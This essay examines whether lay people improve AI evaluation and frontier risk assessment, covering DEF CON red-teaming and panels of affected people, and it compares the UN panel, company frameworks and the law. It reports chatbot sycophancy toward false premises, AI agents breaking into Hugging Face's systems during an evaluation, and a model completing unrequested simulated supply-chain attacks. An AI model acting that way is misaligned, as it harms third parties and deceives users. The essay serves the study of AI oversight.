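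The *BMJ*, a British medical journal, began asking patients and carers to review research papers in 2014. It asks them different questions from those it asks scientists, such as whether a study matters to people with the condition, whether they could live with the treatment, and whether the researchers measured the right outcomes. *Perspectives on involvement in the peer-review process* (Schroter and colleagues, 2018) surveyed patient reviewers at the *BMJ* and another journal about their experience. The survey is useful for running the scheme, but it can't show whether patient review improved the papers. That would require randomly assigning papers to either a patient reviewer or an additional scientist.

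Some comments seem to depend on having had the illness. *Who should I involve in my research and why?* (Staley, Elliott and colleagues, 2021) describes a panel of people with mental health problems who reviewed information sheets for research volunteers. One study planned to scan the brains of people with psychosis. All the members could comment on the wording, but only the one who had experienced psychosis pointed out that, if he was feeling paranoid, he would need to know exactly which music would play in the scanner before agreeing to take part. In another case, a member of the public with no such experience suggested removing the word "recovery", saying that nobody recovers from mental illness, which is false and could have offended the volunteers.

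Even consulting people with the right diagnosis may not be enough. The charity Parkinson's UK assembled a panel diverse in age, sex and ethnicity, and it strongly disliked a proposed device for managing medicines because it was too big to carry around. But the device was meant for housebound people, and everyone on the panel was well enough to travel to a meeting in London. The patients with severe symptoms whom the researcher had consulted earlier were enthusiastic about it. Staley and colleagues are long-standing advocates of patient involvement and chose these examples to make a point, so we can't tell from them how often such mistakes happen. The examples do show why Larch's company couldn't treat one former sufferer as a spokesman for everyone who has had a delusion.

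A few randomised trials have measured the effects of involving lay people. In *Involving patients in setting priorities for healthcare improvement* (2014), Boivin and colleagues randomly assigned six communities in Quebec to choose priorities for their health services with or without patients. The groups with patients put more weight on access to care and helping people look after themselves, while professionals on their own put more weight on the technical quality of treatment for single diseases. Involving patients raised the cost of the process by 17%. This is strong evidence that patients can change a decision, but whether they improved it depends on which priorities one prefers.

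*Impact of patient and public involvement on enrolment and retention in clinical trials* (Crocker and colleagues, 2018) combined the results of earlier studies. Patient involvement raised the odds that an invited person would join a trial by about 16%, with a plausible range from 1% to 34%. If 30% of invited people would normally join, about 33% would join with patient involvement. The effect appeared larger when the people involved had lived with the condition, but that comparison was exploratory. Better recruitment makes a trial faster and more likely to give a clear answer, but Crocker and colleagues didn't measure whether the answers were more accurate.

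## What has public involvement contributed to AI evaluation?

Medical research leaves it unclear whether involving lay people makes results more accurate, but Matias and Price (2025) argue that it does in AI. In *How public involvement can improve the science of AI*, they claim that people with experience-based expertise improve an evaluation's design, data collection and interpretation of results. J. Nathan Matias founded the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University, and Megan Price directs the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), a non-profit that applies statistics to human rights abuses. In HRDAG's *The Data are Clear* (2025), Price writes that many scientists and developers think involving affected people is ethical but fear it will make the science worse.

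HRDAG's *New Research Shows Community Engagement Improves the Validity and Reliability* gives a five-part argument for public involvement. People who disagree can commit in advance to a shared test and accept its outcome, which Matias and Price call equipoise. The public can also help researchers measure the right thing, explain why a system behaves as it does, correct biased predictions, and interpret the findings.

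Equipoise mostly adds legitimacy. Suppose Larch's company and a group of former sufferers agree before the test that endorsing delusions in 30% of month-long conversations would be too much. Their agreement stops either side from changing the standard after seeing the result, though it doesn't make the test more accurate.

Public involvement could make evaluations more accurate by improving how they measure outcomes. HRDAG gives the example of researchers who look only at costs to judge whether AI in healthcare has improved patients' health. Costs can also fall because patients have stopped going to the doctor. A patient could point this out, but so could another researcher. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) found a well-known mistake of this kind by comparing an American tool's scores with medical records. The tool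 predicted costs, so it underestimated how ill Black patients were.

### Police complaints and a welfare score

Matias and Price's most persuasive example comes from Chicago, where the police department published summaries of complaints against its officers but not the complaints themselves. In 2020 a judge ordered the department to release the text after a lawsuit by the Invisible Institute, a journalism organisation. The institute organised hundreds of volunteers to read and categorise the documents. Its data director and an HRDAG data scientist then used the volunteers' labels to train a model that sorted the rest. Some complaints that the volunteers classed as sexual assault or rape appeared in the police summaries as something more routine, such as an inappropriate search.

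Some of the improvement may have come from a better form rather than from the volunteers who filled it in. According to *How public involvement can improve the science of AI*, officials had given each complaint a single category, so an assault during a search could go uncounted. Paid law students with a better form might have found the same thing. But a better form wouldn't explain how the volunteers found a new question to ask. They noticed how often people complained that the police hadn't responded to a missing-person report. Two researchers followed this up, and their investigation won a Pulitzer Prize.

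A reanalysis of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool is closer to AI evaluation than the work of the Chicago volunteers, who used a model to examine the police. The tool helps welfare officials in a Pennsylvania county decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. Its original evaluation used a standard measure, the chance that the tool ranks a randomly chosen family with a bad outcome above a randomly chosen family without one. The reanalysis, by HRDAG and the American Civil Liberties Union, found a bias against Black families that this measure had missed.

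These invented figures show how that can happen, taking a child's removal from the home as the bad outcome:

| Child removed | Child not removed | How often the tool ranks the first family higher |
|---|---|---|
| White family | White family | 80% |
| Black family | Black family | 80% |
| Black family | White family | 92% |
| White family | Black family | 60% |

If the four pairings are equally common, the overall figure is 78%, and the tool does equally well within each race. But 40% of the time, a Black family whose child stays at home outranks a white family whose child is removed. The opposite mistake happens only 8% of the time.

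Finding a flaw like this takes statistics. HRDAG credits the public's involvement but doesn't name anything a parent noticed first. A parent might still have helped explain the gap, for instance by pointing out that the county has more records on families who use public clinics.

Price concludes that "the data are clear", which is too strong. The article relies heavily on its authors' own projects, and neither example compares volunteers with extra specialists at the same cost. Matias and Price discuss the objections that public judgements are subjective, unreliable, hard to generalise from and difficult to organise. They answer that other sciences have long dealt with these problems. They also acknowledge concerns about consent and labour when the public only supplies data.

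### Two thousand people and eight chatbots

The public's most visible role in AI evaluation has been testing. In August 2023, visitors to DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas, tried to make chatbots misbehave in a contest backed by the White House. Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* names Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI among the companies that supplied models. Contestants had 50 minutes to attempt 21 tasks, according to *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security*. Most had come for the convention, but one of the organisers also flew in 220 students.

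OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reproduces the organisers' summary of the event, in which 2,244 participants held more than 17,000 conversations with eight models. Contestants submitted 2,702 attempts for judging. ITPro Today reports that the judges accepted 76% of the attempts to produce faulty maths and 61% of those to produce false geography, but only 20% of the attempts to make a chatbot excuse human rights violations. Telling a chatbot to ignore its previous instructions failed in all 580 tries.

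These percentages don't measure how often chatbots fail in ordinary use. Contestants chose what to submit, presumably the attempts they thought had worked, and there were only about 16% as many submissions as conversations. The organisers also pooled models with very different safeguards and didn't label the results by company. The contest therefore showed which failures a crowd could find easily, but not which model was safest.

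Its most useful finding was that ordinary conversation can lead a chatbot to give false answers. Contestants often succeeded by asking a question that contained a false assumption. One asked about the economic effects of Qatar being the world's biggest iron producer, which it isn't, and the chatbot described Qatar's large reserves of ore. The organisers warned that people who merely share their preferences, or sound sure of themselves, could lead a chatbot to tell them what they want to hear. This tendency is now much better known, partly because chatbots have endorsed some users' delusions.

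But specialists had already found the tendency. Months earlier, Perez and colleagues (2022) had reported in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* that larger models were more likely to repeat a user's stated views back to them. The DEF CON crowd usefully confirmed the problem in many more settings.

### Pictures, elections and a neighbourhood in Tulsa

Adversarial Nibbler, an online challenge that began in July 2023, asked the public to find innocent-looking requests that made image generators produce harmful pictures. For example, a request for someone lying in red paint might produce what looks like a corpse. *Adversarial Nibbler* (Quaye, Parrish and colleagues, 2024) reports that automatic filters had passed 14% of the images that people judged harmful. This is good evidence that filters need human checking, but it doesn't show whether the people checking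 have to come from outside the company that makes the image generator.

In January 2024, the AI Democracy Projects had more than 40 people, including state and local election officials, test five leading models on questions about voting. In *Seeking Reliable Election Information? Don't Trust AI* (2024), Angwin, Nelson and Palta report that the panel rated about half of the answers inaccurate and 40% harmful. Four of the five models wrongly stated that Nevada voters had to register weeks before the election, although the state allows same-day registration. An official who answers voters' questions would spot this error at once, but most AI engineers wouldn't. Such officials are specialists in elections, however, so the project is evidence for consulting more kinds of experts rather than lay people.

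In February 2024, organisers held an event in Greenwood, a historically Black district of Tulsa, Oklahoma. They called it "purple-teaming" because it emphasised collaboration more than attack. Participants tested AI and discussed how it might affect areas of Black life. One participant thought most people there were close to beginners and the event had tried to teach them too much at once, like giving "caviar to a baby".

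These organisers wanted different things from the public. Researchers who interviewed 28 people involved in red-teaming distinguish instrumental feedback, which helps to improve a system, from deliberative feedback, which lets the public oversee the people who run it. Adversarial Nibbler was mainly instrumental, Greenwood mainly deliberative, and DEF CON a mixture. This distinction affects how to judge the results. Counting new failures would be an unfair test of Greenwood, where residents wanted to understand what was coming. Nor would evidence that participants had learned something show that a model had become safer.

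### What later exercises added

The models that people tested in 2023 are out of date, so the early events are more useful as lessons in how to design such events. DEF CON's organisers changed their approach in August 2024. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red Teaming* (2024) describes the second contest as "less flashy and more procedural", with participants reporting flaws in a single model instead of looking for one-off tricks that worked on several. *To Err is AI* (2024) reports that 495 hackers took part. A panel from the model's developer, the Allen Institute for AI, decided which reports justified a change to the model's documentation and paid for those reports.

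This made it possible to trace a finding to a decision, as the InterAcademy Council did using the published comments on the IPCC's glacier error. The developer still had control, because its staff judged the reports and were changing the documentation, which is a smaller step than fixing the model.

The *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report*, from the Singapore government's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes how participants tested four models for cultural stereotypes in English and in regional languages. University of Tokyo's *Event Report* (2024) explains that IMDA organised the exercise because most red-teaming focused on the West. Teams from nine Asia-Pacific countries met in November 2024, and more than 300 people from seven countries joined online. An engineer who doesn't speak Thai can't tell whether a joke in Thai insults people from a particular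 province, so a company needs testers from the culture. They don't necessarily have to be lay people, since a Thai linguist could also judge the joke.

All these events tested what a model said without studying how it affected the people who read it. DEF CON, for example, showed that a chatbot would invent facts about Qatar, but nobody studied what happens when a student puts those facts in an essay. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) calls a model's immediate outputs first-order effects and the longer-term consequences of using it second-order effects. It recommends red-teaming to find possible failures, then field tests to learn how often they occur in normal use.

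Work with affected people in 2026 came closer to this. *DelusionEval* used real conversations that had gone wrong, and the Human Line Project's accounts described what happened to users and their families afterwards. Because of their experience, the 18 people who supplied transcripts could show how a model behaves after hundreds of messages from someone in trouble, which 2,244 contestants with 50 minutes each could hardly have found.

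Interest in public participation has grown. In July 2026, the Coalition for Independent Technology Research announced a network for participatory AI research, after more than a hundred people had responded to Matias and Price's article (*Participatory AI Research Network*, 2026). The network's value will be easier to judge once its members have published some evaluations.

### Can lay people foresee harms?

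People can also help by imagining harms before they occur. *Particip-AI* (Mun, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 295 Americans of various ethnicities and ages. Participants read descriptions of a chatbot-like technology and of a much stronger version five to ten years away. Each chose a task that AI might transform, then described what could happen if someone misused the AI, if it worked badly, and if nobody developed it for that task.

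When participants thought about misuse, 35% mentioned social or psychological effects, including manipulation (13%) and mental harm (12%). About 6% mentioned human extinction. When they thought about AI that performed badly, they mostly mentioned economic losses (34%) and physical effects such as injury (30%). Despite these worries, 83% thought someone should develop the use they had chosen.

Mun and colleagues compared participants' answers with experts' lists of harms. The participants raised distrust of institutions and stalled progress, which the experts had not covered or had covered in less detail. The experts more often raised environmental harms and the treatment of workers who label data.

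A longer list of harms is better only if the additions are plausible, and nobody has checked which of these harms came true. The survey is also not much evidence that the public foresaw chatbot delusions. One of its examples of mental harm is a learner who loses confidence after repeated misunderstandings, which is a different problem. The participants came from an online platform and were probably more comfortable with technology than most Americans. Mun and colleagues used GPT-4 to categorise three-quarters of the written answers.

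But the survey was cheap. The median participant took 25 minutes and earned $9.67 an hour, so pay totaled roughly $1,200, which many specialists would charge for a day or two of work. At this price, a company could run such a survey even if it expected only one useful addition, though it would still need specialists to sort through the answers.

### When raters disagree

Companies most often ask outsiders to rate a model's answers, and the raters often disagree. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), Kumar and colleagues asked 17,280 people to rate online comments. Young adults, LGBTQ people and those who had suffered harassment were more likely to call a comment toxic. In *DICES Dataset* (2023), Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues had more than 100 people from different backgrounds rate each of 350 chatbot conversations, because averaging the ratings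 of a few people would hide such differences.

Some disagreement between raters is noise. Suppose seven of ten older raters call one of Larch's replies harmful, but five of ten younger raters do. If the two groups held the same views, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about half the time. If the counts were 70 of 100 and 50 of 100, chance would produce such a gap less than 1% of the time. Asking the same people again a month later would also help identify noise, since someone who changes her answer for no reason isn't expressing a settled view.

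Other disagreements are informative. For example, Larch might tell a user, "You don't owe an explanation to people who doubt you." Most raters would find this supportive. The peer support worker would call it dangerous, because he stopped talking to his family in the first week of his delusion and nobody else was likely to challenge it. Other raters may change their minds when they hear this, and the company can check whether users do withdraw from their families after such replies. Averaging the ratings would hide the warning, because a reply that only five out of 100 raters recognise as dangerous would score 95% safe.

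The rest of the disagreement is about taste or values. If the bus driver dislikes swearing and the council's technician doesn't mind it, neither has made a mistake. The company can publish both groups' ratings or let users choose a setting, but it can't find the correct amount of swearing by hiring more raters.

A group's ratings can also reflect prejudice. *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2022) found that people who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs were less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic and more likely to rate African American English as toxic. So adding groups to a panel doesn't necessarily improve its average rating. The company has to ask people for their reasons, as it did when the council's technician explained her 40% estimate, and then check any factual claims they make.

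Users' preferences can make a model more dangerous. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT excessively flattering. The company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that it had begun training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. Some expert testers thought the model seemed slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway, partly because users in a trial liked it. Users' enjoyment of the answers was a poor guide to whether the model was safe for them.

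### The break-in at Hugging Face

Sometimes the affected party finds out about a harm before the developer understands it. AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July 2026, and Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI did not establish until 20 July that its own agents, which had been taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation, were probably responsible. The 16 and 20 July dates are from OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

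Those four days show that a developer can run an evaluation without knowing what its models are doing to someone else. Anyone who assessed the evaluation only from OpenAI's side during that period would have missed its most serious result. OpenAI might have traced the attack without the disclosure, but relying on that would be unwise.

Hugging Face had a stake in the outcome, but it was hardly a layperson, since its engineers can recognize a break-in. If the same agents had entered the town council's network, its technician might have noticed a strange login, but a council without a technician might never have known. The incident supports listening to victims who can detect an intrusion, and it suggests that less skilled victims need somebody to check for intrusions on their behalf.

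### Is participation mostly for show?

Critics say companies often involve the public for appearances. In *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020), Sloane and colleagues call this "participation-washing" and warn that it can also disguise unpaid work. A community college student who took part at DEF CON similarly thought the event made companies look open while they collected data that was more valuable to them than anyone's opinion.

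*Co-research in the development of AI and digital health tools*, a systematic review of tools for cancer care, found that researchers mostly measured whether people liked a tool and could use it. Few tested whether participation had made the tool fairer or more trustworthy. The review warns that participation may become "procedural rather than substantive", with little evidence that it affects decisions about safety.

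Users also have difficulty learning what companies do with their feedback. Most chatbots have buttons for rating or reporting an answer, but one AI ethics specialist working in the industry said that nobody outside knows how those clicks affect later training. In the United States, people who look for flaws without an invitation can lose their accounts or face a lawsuit, because no law specifically protects good-faith testing of these models. A company can therefore invite the public to test a model at an event while discouraging people from testing it on their own.

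Matias and Price expect some of this conflict. In a passage quoted in Inkstain's *Quoting Nathan Mathias and Megan Price* (2025), they compare transparency to a race between people trying to advance knowledge and people trying to prevent it. On that view, a company's resistance is a reason for outsiders to keep developing better methods rather than a sign that public evaluation has failed.

The criticism that public participation is cosmetic is a good one, but it applies only to particular exercises. Larch's company could answer it by publishing every suggestion, along with what it changed in response or why it rejected the suggestion. If the peer support worker's comment led to tests lasting several weeks, his participation was not cosmetic, even if the company also benefited from the publicity. If 40 people gave up a weekend and the company can't name one thing it did differently, the critics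 are probably right.

Influence shouldn't be the only test, since a company may have good reasons to reject every suggestion in a weak batch. Organisers also shouldn't define influence too narrowly. *From Fitting Participation to Forging Relationships* (2024) argues that projects tend to fit people into an existing process and give them no chance to imagine a different one. It calls for intermediaries to attend to dissent from people whom a system affects but who don't use it. In Larch's case, a town council might want to ask why the model needs access to other machines at all, but a form with boxes for rating answers would leave no room for that question.

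### Who speaks for ten million users?

A more difficult objection is that a general-purpose model has no obvious group of affected people. *AI-Augmented Prevention Science Needs Community-Engaged Prevention Science* describes how researchers revised a tool that decides which homeless people get priority for housing. Black people who had been homeless had real decision-making roles in the project. The researchers knew what the tool was for and whom it would affect, so they could find the right people to involve. Matias and Price's main examples also involve limited groups, such as people who complained about Chicago's police or families in one county.

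Larch may have 10 million users, who will ask it about tax, grief and chemistry, and it could also harm people who have never heard of it. Sieber, Brandusescu and colleagues (2024), in *What is civic participation in artificial intelligence?*, add that it is harder for citizens to take part because AI is opaque, keeps changing and takes a lot of resources to examine. For example, the company could replace Larch after a panel has spent months learning about it.

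Inviting a larger crowd doesn't solve this. If 0.2% of users bring Larch a delusional belief, as its assessors assumed, a random sample of 295 users has about a 55% chance of including none of them. A random sample the size of the DEF CON crowd would include only four or five. A company that wants to learn about delusions should look for people who have had them, as the Human Line Project did.

This suggests organising participation around a harm rather than the model. There is no community of Larch users, but there are people recovering from chatbot delusions, technicians who maintain small networks, and Thai speakers who would recognise an insult. *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* (Suresh et al., 2024) suggests something similar. Communities would shape particular uses of a model, and rules and tools shared across a field, such as health care, would connect those uses to the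 underlying general model.

The reply works only for harms that someone has already recognised. The company could not have recruited survivors of chatbot delusions before anyone had experienced them, so it also needs broad surveys and a way for people to report unexpected harms. The reply also leaves out harms that don't affect a particular group. For example, no support group would form if Larch made everyone slightly worse at arguing with people they disagree with.

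Organising by harm helps least with the catastrophic risks that dominate frontier assessments. There has been no AI-assisted epidemic, for example, so a company can't ask survivors what its tests missed. None of these exercises tested whether lay people improve estimates of the risk of biological attacks, large-scale cyberattacks or loss of control over a model. DEF CON included some cybersecurity tasks, but getting a chatbot to reveal a hidden credit card number is weak evidence about the risk of an attack on a power grid. The 153 novices in the laboratory trial were test subjects, not assessors.

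## Who has a say in frontier AI risk assessments today?

Most public tests of AI so far have been one-off events. A few standing bodies produce the assessments that governments and companies rely on, and almost everyone who works on these assessments is a specialist. Non-experts can sometimes report a harm, speak at a conference or send comments through an organisation, but hardly anyone is required to respond.

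### The UN's scientific panel

The closest AI counterpart to the IPCC is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) created it to assess existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of non-military AI. Its 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General had to pick candidates for their "outstanding expertise in artificial intelligence and related fields" and balance regions and sexes. No more than two could share a nationality or an affiliation.

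Anyone could apply to join the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The panel's *FAQ* reports more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries in just over five weeks. About 1.5% of applicants got a place. Three UN bodies screened the applicants, according to the Inquirer, which also reports that the Trump administration objected to "the nontransparent way" the UN chose the panel. Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate who chairs the panel with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, seems closest to a lay member, though she has worked on disinformation for years and is an expert on that subject.

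The General Assembly included "inclusive participation" among the panel's guiding principles. In practice, this seems to mean members from many countries and disciplines. The panel's FAQ mentions only working groups and informal consultation with external experts as ways to engage stakeholders. The peer support worker who advised Larch's company is a stakeholder but has no credentials, so his participation would depend on whether the panel counted him as an expert. Informal consultation also has no deadline, public record or promise of a reply.

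Everyone else has to rely on their government. The panel's chairs update the General Assembly up to twice a year and listen to its members' views. The UN does not review or approve the panel's findings, so governments have less power here than at the IPCC, where they approve the summaries line by line.

### Three months, 60 meetings and no outside review

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026. Its members produced the report within three months of first meeting, in one three-day gathering and more than 60 online meetings. The IPCC's two rounds of review alone take longer than three months. The panel's account of its process mentions no outside review. It calls the report a foundation for "wider consultation with external experts", so the consultation comes after the report is written.

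This matters because parts of the report cover problems that non-experts are well placed to notice. In one example, machine translation into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". A nurse who speaks Tigrinya could catch that without knowing anything about AI. The panel also argues that evaluators should test the whole system in use, including its users, not just the model. Users would have some of the knowledge needed for such tests.

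The panel's list of gaps in the evidence supports the same conclusion. The panel thinks existing studies of how AI affects individuals capture "snapshots" and miss how the effects build up. The peer support worker made almost the same complaint about Larch's afternoon-long tests.

Some first-hand knowledge did reach the panel through other people's publications. The panel cites 2025 testimony to a US Senate subcommittee by Megan Garcia, whose teenage son killed himself after months of talking to a chatbot, and several psychiatric papers on delusions and chatbots. So an affected person's account can enter the assessment if someone else has published it, as at the IPCC. But the process gave Garcia no chance to see the draft and object if the panel had misunderstood her.

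On its *Preliminary Report* page, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI promises further consultations before the next annual report, which is due in time for a UN meeting in May 2027. That leaves enough time for a proper review if the panel chooses to hold one.

### Would more outsiders threaten the panel's independence?

A week after the report appeared, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden criticised the panel in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026). They point out that the panel named its donors, three governments and a private fund, but not how much each gave or on what conditions, and that it published no declarations of its members' interests. They also object that the panel warns about developers assessing their own models but relies heavily on evidence from developers,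 and that it presented a "smoothed" consensus when it was meant to record scientific disagreement.

Tucker and colleagues want the panel to publish its methods, records of its deliberations, the evidence people submit and its replies to expert feedback. This would let the retired bus driver see how the panel reached a conclusion, but it wouldn't entitle him to comment on it. Even the panel's critics are mostly asking for better expert review. One of them, Virginia Dignum, sat on the UN advisory body that proposed the panel, so she isn't opposed to the idea of it.

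Their complaint about priorities has more to do with the public. They think the report treats frontier AI and catastrophic risk much more fully than the everyday harms of existing systems, and note that this matches the research interests of some prominent panel members. The panel may have good reasons for its emphasis, but scientific expertise alone can't settle how much attention to give each kind of harm, because that is partly a value judgement.

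The argument for limiting outsiders' involvement is that the most influential outsiders will rarely be ordinary members of the public. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Oweke describes the negotiations that created the panel. Developing countries, whose bloc Oweke had represented in UN talks on AI, wanted governments to give the panel some guidance and have more say in nominating experts. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. Nearly everyone agreed on protecting the panel from big technology companies, but four of its 40 members have their main jobs at American ones.

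CADE's *Global Digital Justice Forum urges rights-based, independent and inclusive design* describes a joint response by civil society groups to a UN survey about the panel's terms of reference. The groups called for an inclusive design but also wanted to exclude actors with industry backing. Technology companies are stakeholders too, so meeting both demands requires somebody to decide which stakeholders to include.

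Letting outsiders comment on the findings threatens independence much less than giving them a vote. At the IPCC, a lobbyist's comment can't change a number unless the authors agree with it. The UN panel could adopt a shorter version of the IPCC's comment process without anyone's permission because, as Oweke explains, governments couldn't agree on detailed rules and so left the panel to write its own.

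The need for speed is a more serious obstacle. On 21 September, less than ten weeks after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in by OpenAI's agents, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI issued its first thematic brief, on that incident. The panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) calls the brief an "advance unedited version". Oweke notes that such briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports. A long public consultation would have made the brief too late for the governments meeting in New York that week.

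Even so, the panel could have asked a few people who run small networks what they would have noticed during such an attack. The UN Secretary-General's later invitation was narrower. He encouraged experts from frontier AI companies and AI safety institutes to engage with the panel, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*.

### The Global Dialogue on AI Governance

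The same UN resolution created a more open meeting, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which brings together governments and "all relevant stakeholders" for up to two days a year. The first was in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The Dialogue includes a session for all stakeholders, a segment for senior government figures, a presentation of the panel's report and thematic discussions.

Two days leaves little time for anyone other than governments. If each of the UN's 193 member states spoke for three minutes, they would use more than nine and a half hours. The panel's FAQ describes the other participants as representatives of universities, industry, civil society and the technical community, so a person without an organisation may struggle to get in. Travel is also expensive, and the General Assembly encourages donors to pay for participants from developing countries but doesn't guarantee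 the money.

The Dialogue doesn't write or approve the assessment either. The panel published its report five days before the Geneva meeting, so an objection raised there could at most affect a later document. Two chairs summarise each Dialogue, and the panel says it will take the outcomes into account, but it hasn't promised to answer particular points. If a data labeller told the meeting that the panel had misdescribed her work, her comment would reach the people who could correct the text only if the chairs included it in their summary.

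The chairs of the 2027 Dialogue must also consider stakeholders' contributions when they seek agreement among governments on AI governance priorities. This gives outsiders some valuable influence over what governments do about AI, but it is a poor way to correct an estimate of how often chatbots endorse delusions.

### The International AI Safety Report

Bengio also chairs the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), an older project that grew out of the first AI safety summit, held in Britain in 2023. More than 100 experts contributed to it. An advisory panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations comments on drafts, but the chair and writers decide what the report includes.

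Drafts have also gone to reviewers from companies and civil society organisations, giving the report a wider review than the UN panel's first report appears to have had. But the organisers choose the reviewers, whereas the IPCC lets people volunteer. A charity that works with people who have had psychosis could pass on what its members know if the organisers asked it, but the peer support worker couldn't register and comment by himself.

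The report also has no public archive of reviewer comments and replies like the IPCC's. If a reviewer pointed out a problem as obvious as the contradiction in the glacier chapter and the writers missed the point, outsiders would probably never find out.

### Inside the companies

Developers make the decisions that matter most for a particular model, and they mostly consult their own staff. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2*, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, then the company's leaders decide. The group can ask for outside opinions, but these are meant to come from independent experts. Stelling and colleagues found that other developers' policies contain almost nothing about public input on acceptable risk.

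The outside assessors are also specialists. METR and Redwood Research, another organisation that studies AI safety, investigated the agents behind the Hugging Face attack. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested OpenAI's Astra before its release. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that in 29.2% of simulated runs, the model completed an attack that nobody had requested, with OpenAI's cybersecurity filters switched off. The council's technician couldn't have designed that test, but she could have told the testers whether their simulated network resembled hers.

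Companies come closest to consulting affected people when they assess mental health risks, but even there they turn first to clinicians. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes work with more than 170 mental health experts, some of whom helped decide how the chatbot should respond to signs of psychosis or suicidal thoughts. When clinicians scored the model's replies, they agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time.

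People who have had delusions could probably help most with the remaining disagreement, for example by explaining how "that must feel very real to you" sounds to someone having a delusion.

### Pledges, audits and the law

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to doing so, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it, according to the Indian news agency ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). This could make assessments much more independent, because evaluators working inside a company can see evidence that a published summary leaves out. It does little for non-expert participation, because the evaluators must be able to follow what happens in a training run.

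On 29 September, six technology companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes its main elements as internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The committee is the only one of these that might well include people without AI training, since many company directors have none. But directors answer to the company and its shareholders, not to the people a model might harm.

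Audit laws such as Illinois's SB 315 can require outside checks that companies would otherwise only promise, but an auditor still needs a standard to check against. If Larch's company audits itself against a policy that leaves out delusions, even a perfect audit won't cover them. Affected people would have more influence if they helped write the standard than if an auditor interviewed them at the end.

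California has given the public a small formal role. SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to set up a way for developers and the public to report "critical safety incidents". The office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's. The definition of an incident covers catastrophic harm, loss of control and the theft of a model, so a family's report of a relative's delusion would probably not qualify. The council's technician might have a better case if an AI agent had injured someone by shutting down a system that people depended on.

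The EU's Code of Practice makes a similar division between experts and the public. Developers should normally have independent outside evaluators test their most capable models, and those evaluators need both technical skill and expertise in the risk. People without these qualifications are involved mainly after release, through monitoring methods the Code suggests but doesn't require, such as collecting user feedback and holding regular dialogues with affected stakeholders. Developers must also describe any outside influence on their decisions, which is a weaker requirement than answering each objection but stronger than anything in the American accord.

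### The World Internet Conference's paper

A Chinese-led effort follows much the same pattern. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), dated November, bases its risk analysis on safety tests, incident records and expert judgement. Its contributors come from more than 50 organisations, including Alibaba Cloud, Tencent, Tsinghua University and SaferAI, the non-profit behind Stelling and colleagues' scores. They include no patients' group or consumer association.

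The paper gives the public a part in governing AI, alongside governments, businesses, research institutions and international organisations, with each contributing according to its strengths. Reporting what goes wrong would suit non-experts best, but fewer than 30% of the 24 countries the paper rates had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The ratings cover 22 indicators and use public information up to the end of August 2026.

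That figure doesn't measure whether an ordinary person could use those arrangements. A country could do well with a system that only companies can report to, but it would then learn only about the harms that companies notice. The break-in at Hugging Face showed that a victim may notice an attack before the developer understands it.

The table compares these bodies with the IPCC, which is still the only one with a duty to answer every comment.

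| Body or rule | Stage | Who may take part | Duty to respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Two drafts of each report | Anyone who declares relevant expertise; governments | Written reply to every comment |
| Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | Review of existing research | 40 appointed experts; other experts, informally | None |
| Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Discussion after the panel reports | Governments and representatives of stakeholders | Chairs write a summary, which the panel says it will consider |
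| International AI Safety Report | Review of existing research | Invited experts, government nominees and chosen reviewers | No public replies |
| Developers' own frameworks | Testing and the decision to release | Staff and selected outside specialists | None to the public |
| Embedded evaluators | Checks inside the company | Outside specialists | None to the public |
| White House accord | Oversight of the company | External auditor and board committee | None to the public |
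| EU Code of Practice | Testing, then monitoring after release | Qualified evaluators; affected people if the developer chooses | Developer describes whether and how outside input affected its decisions |
| California's SB 53 | Reports of incidents | Anyone | State may review the public's reports |
| World Internet Conference | Review of risks and rating of countries | Members and invited experts | None in its account of its methods |

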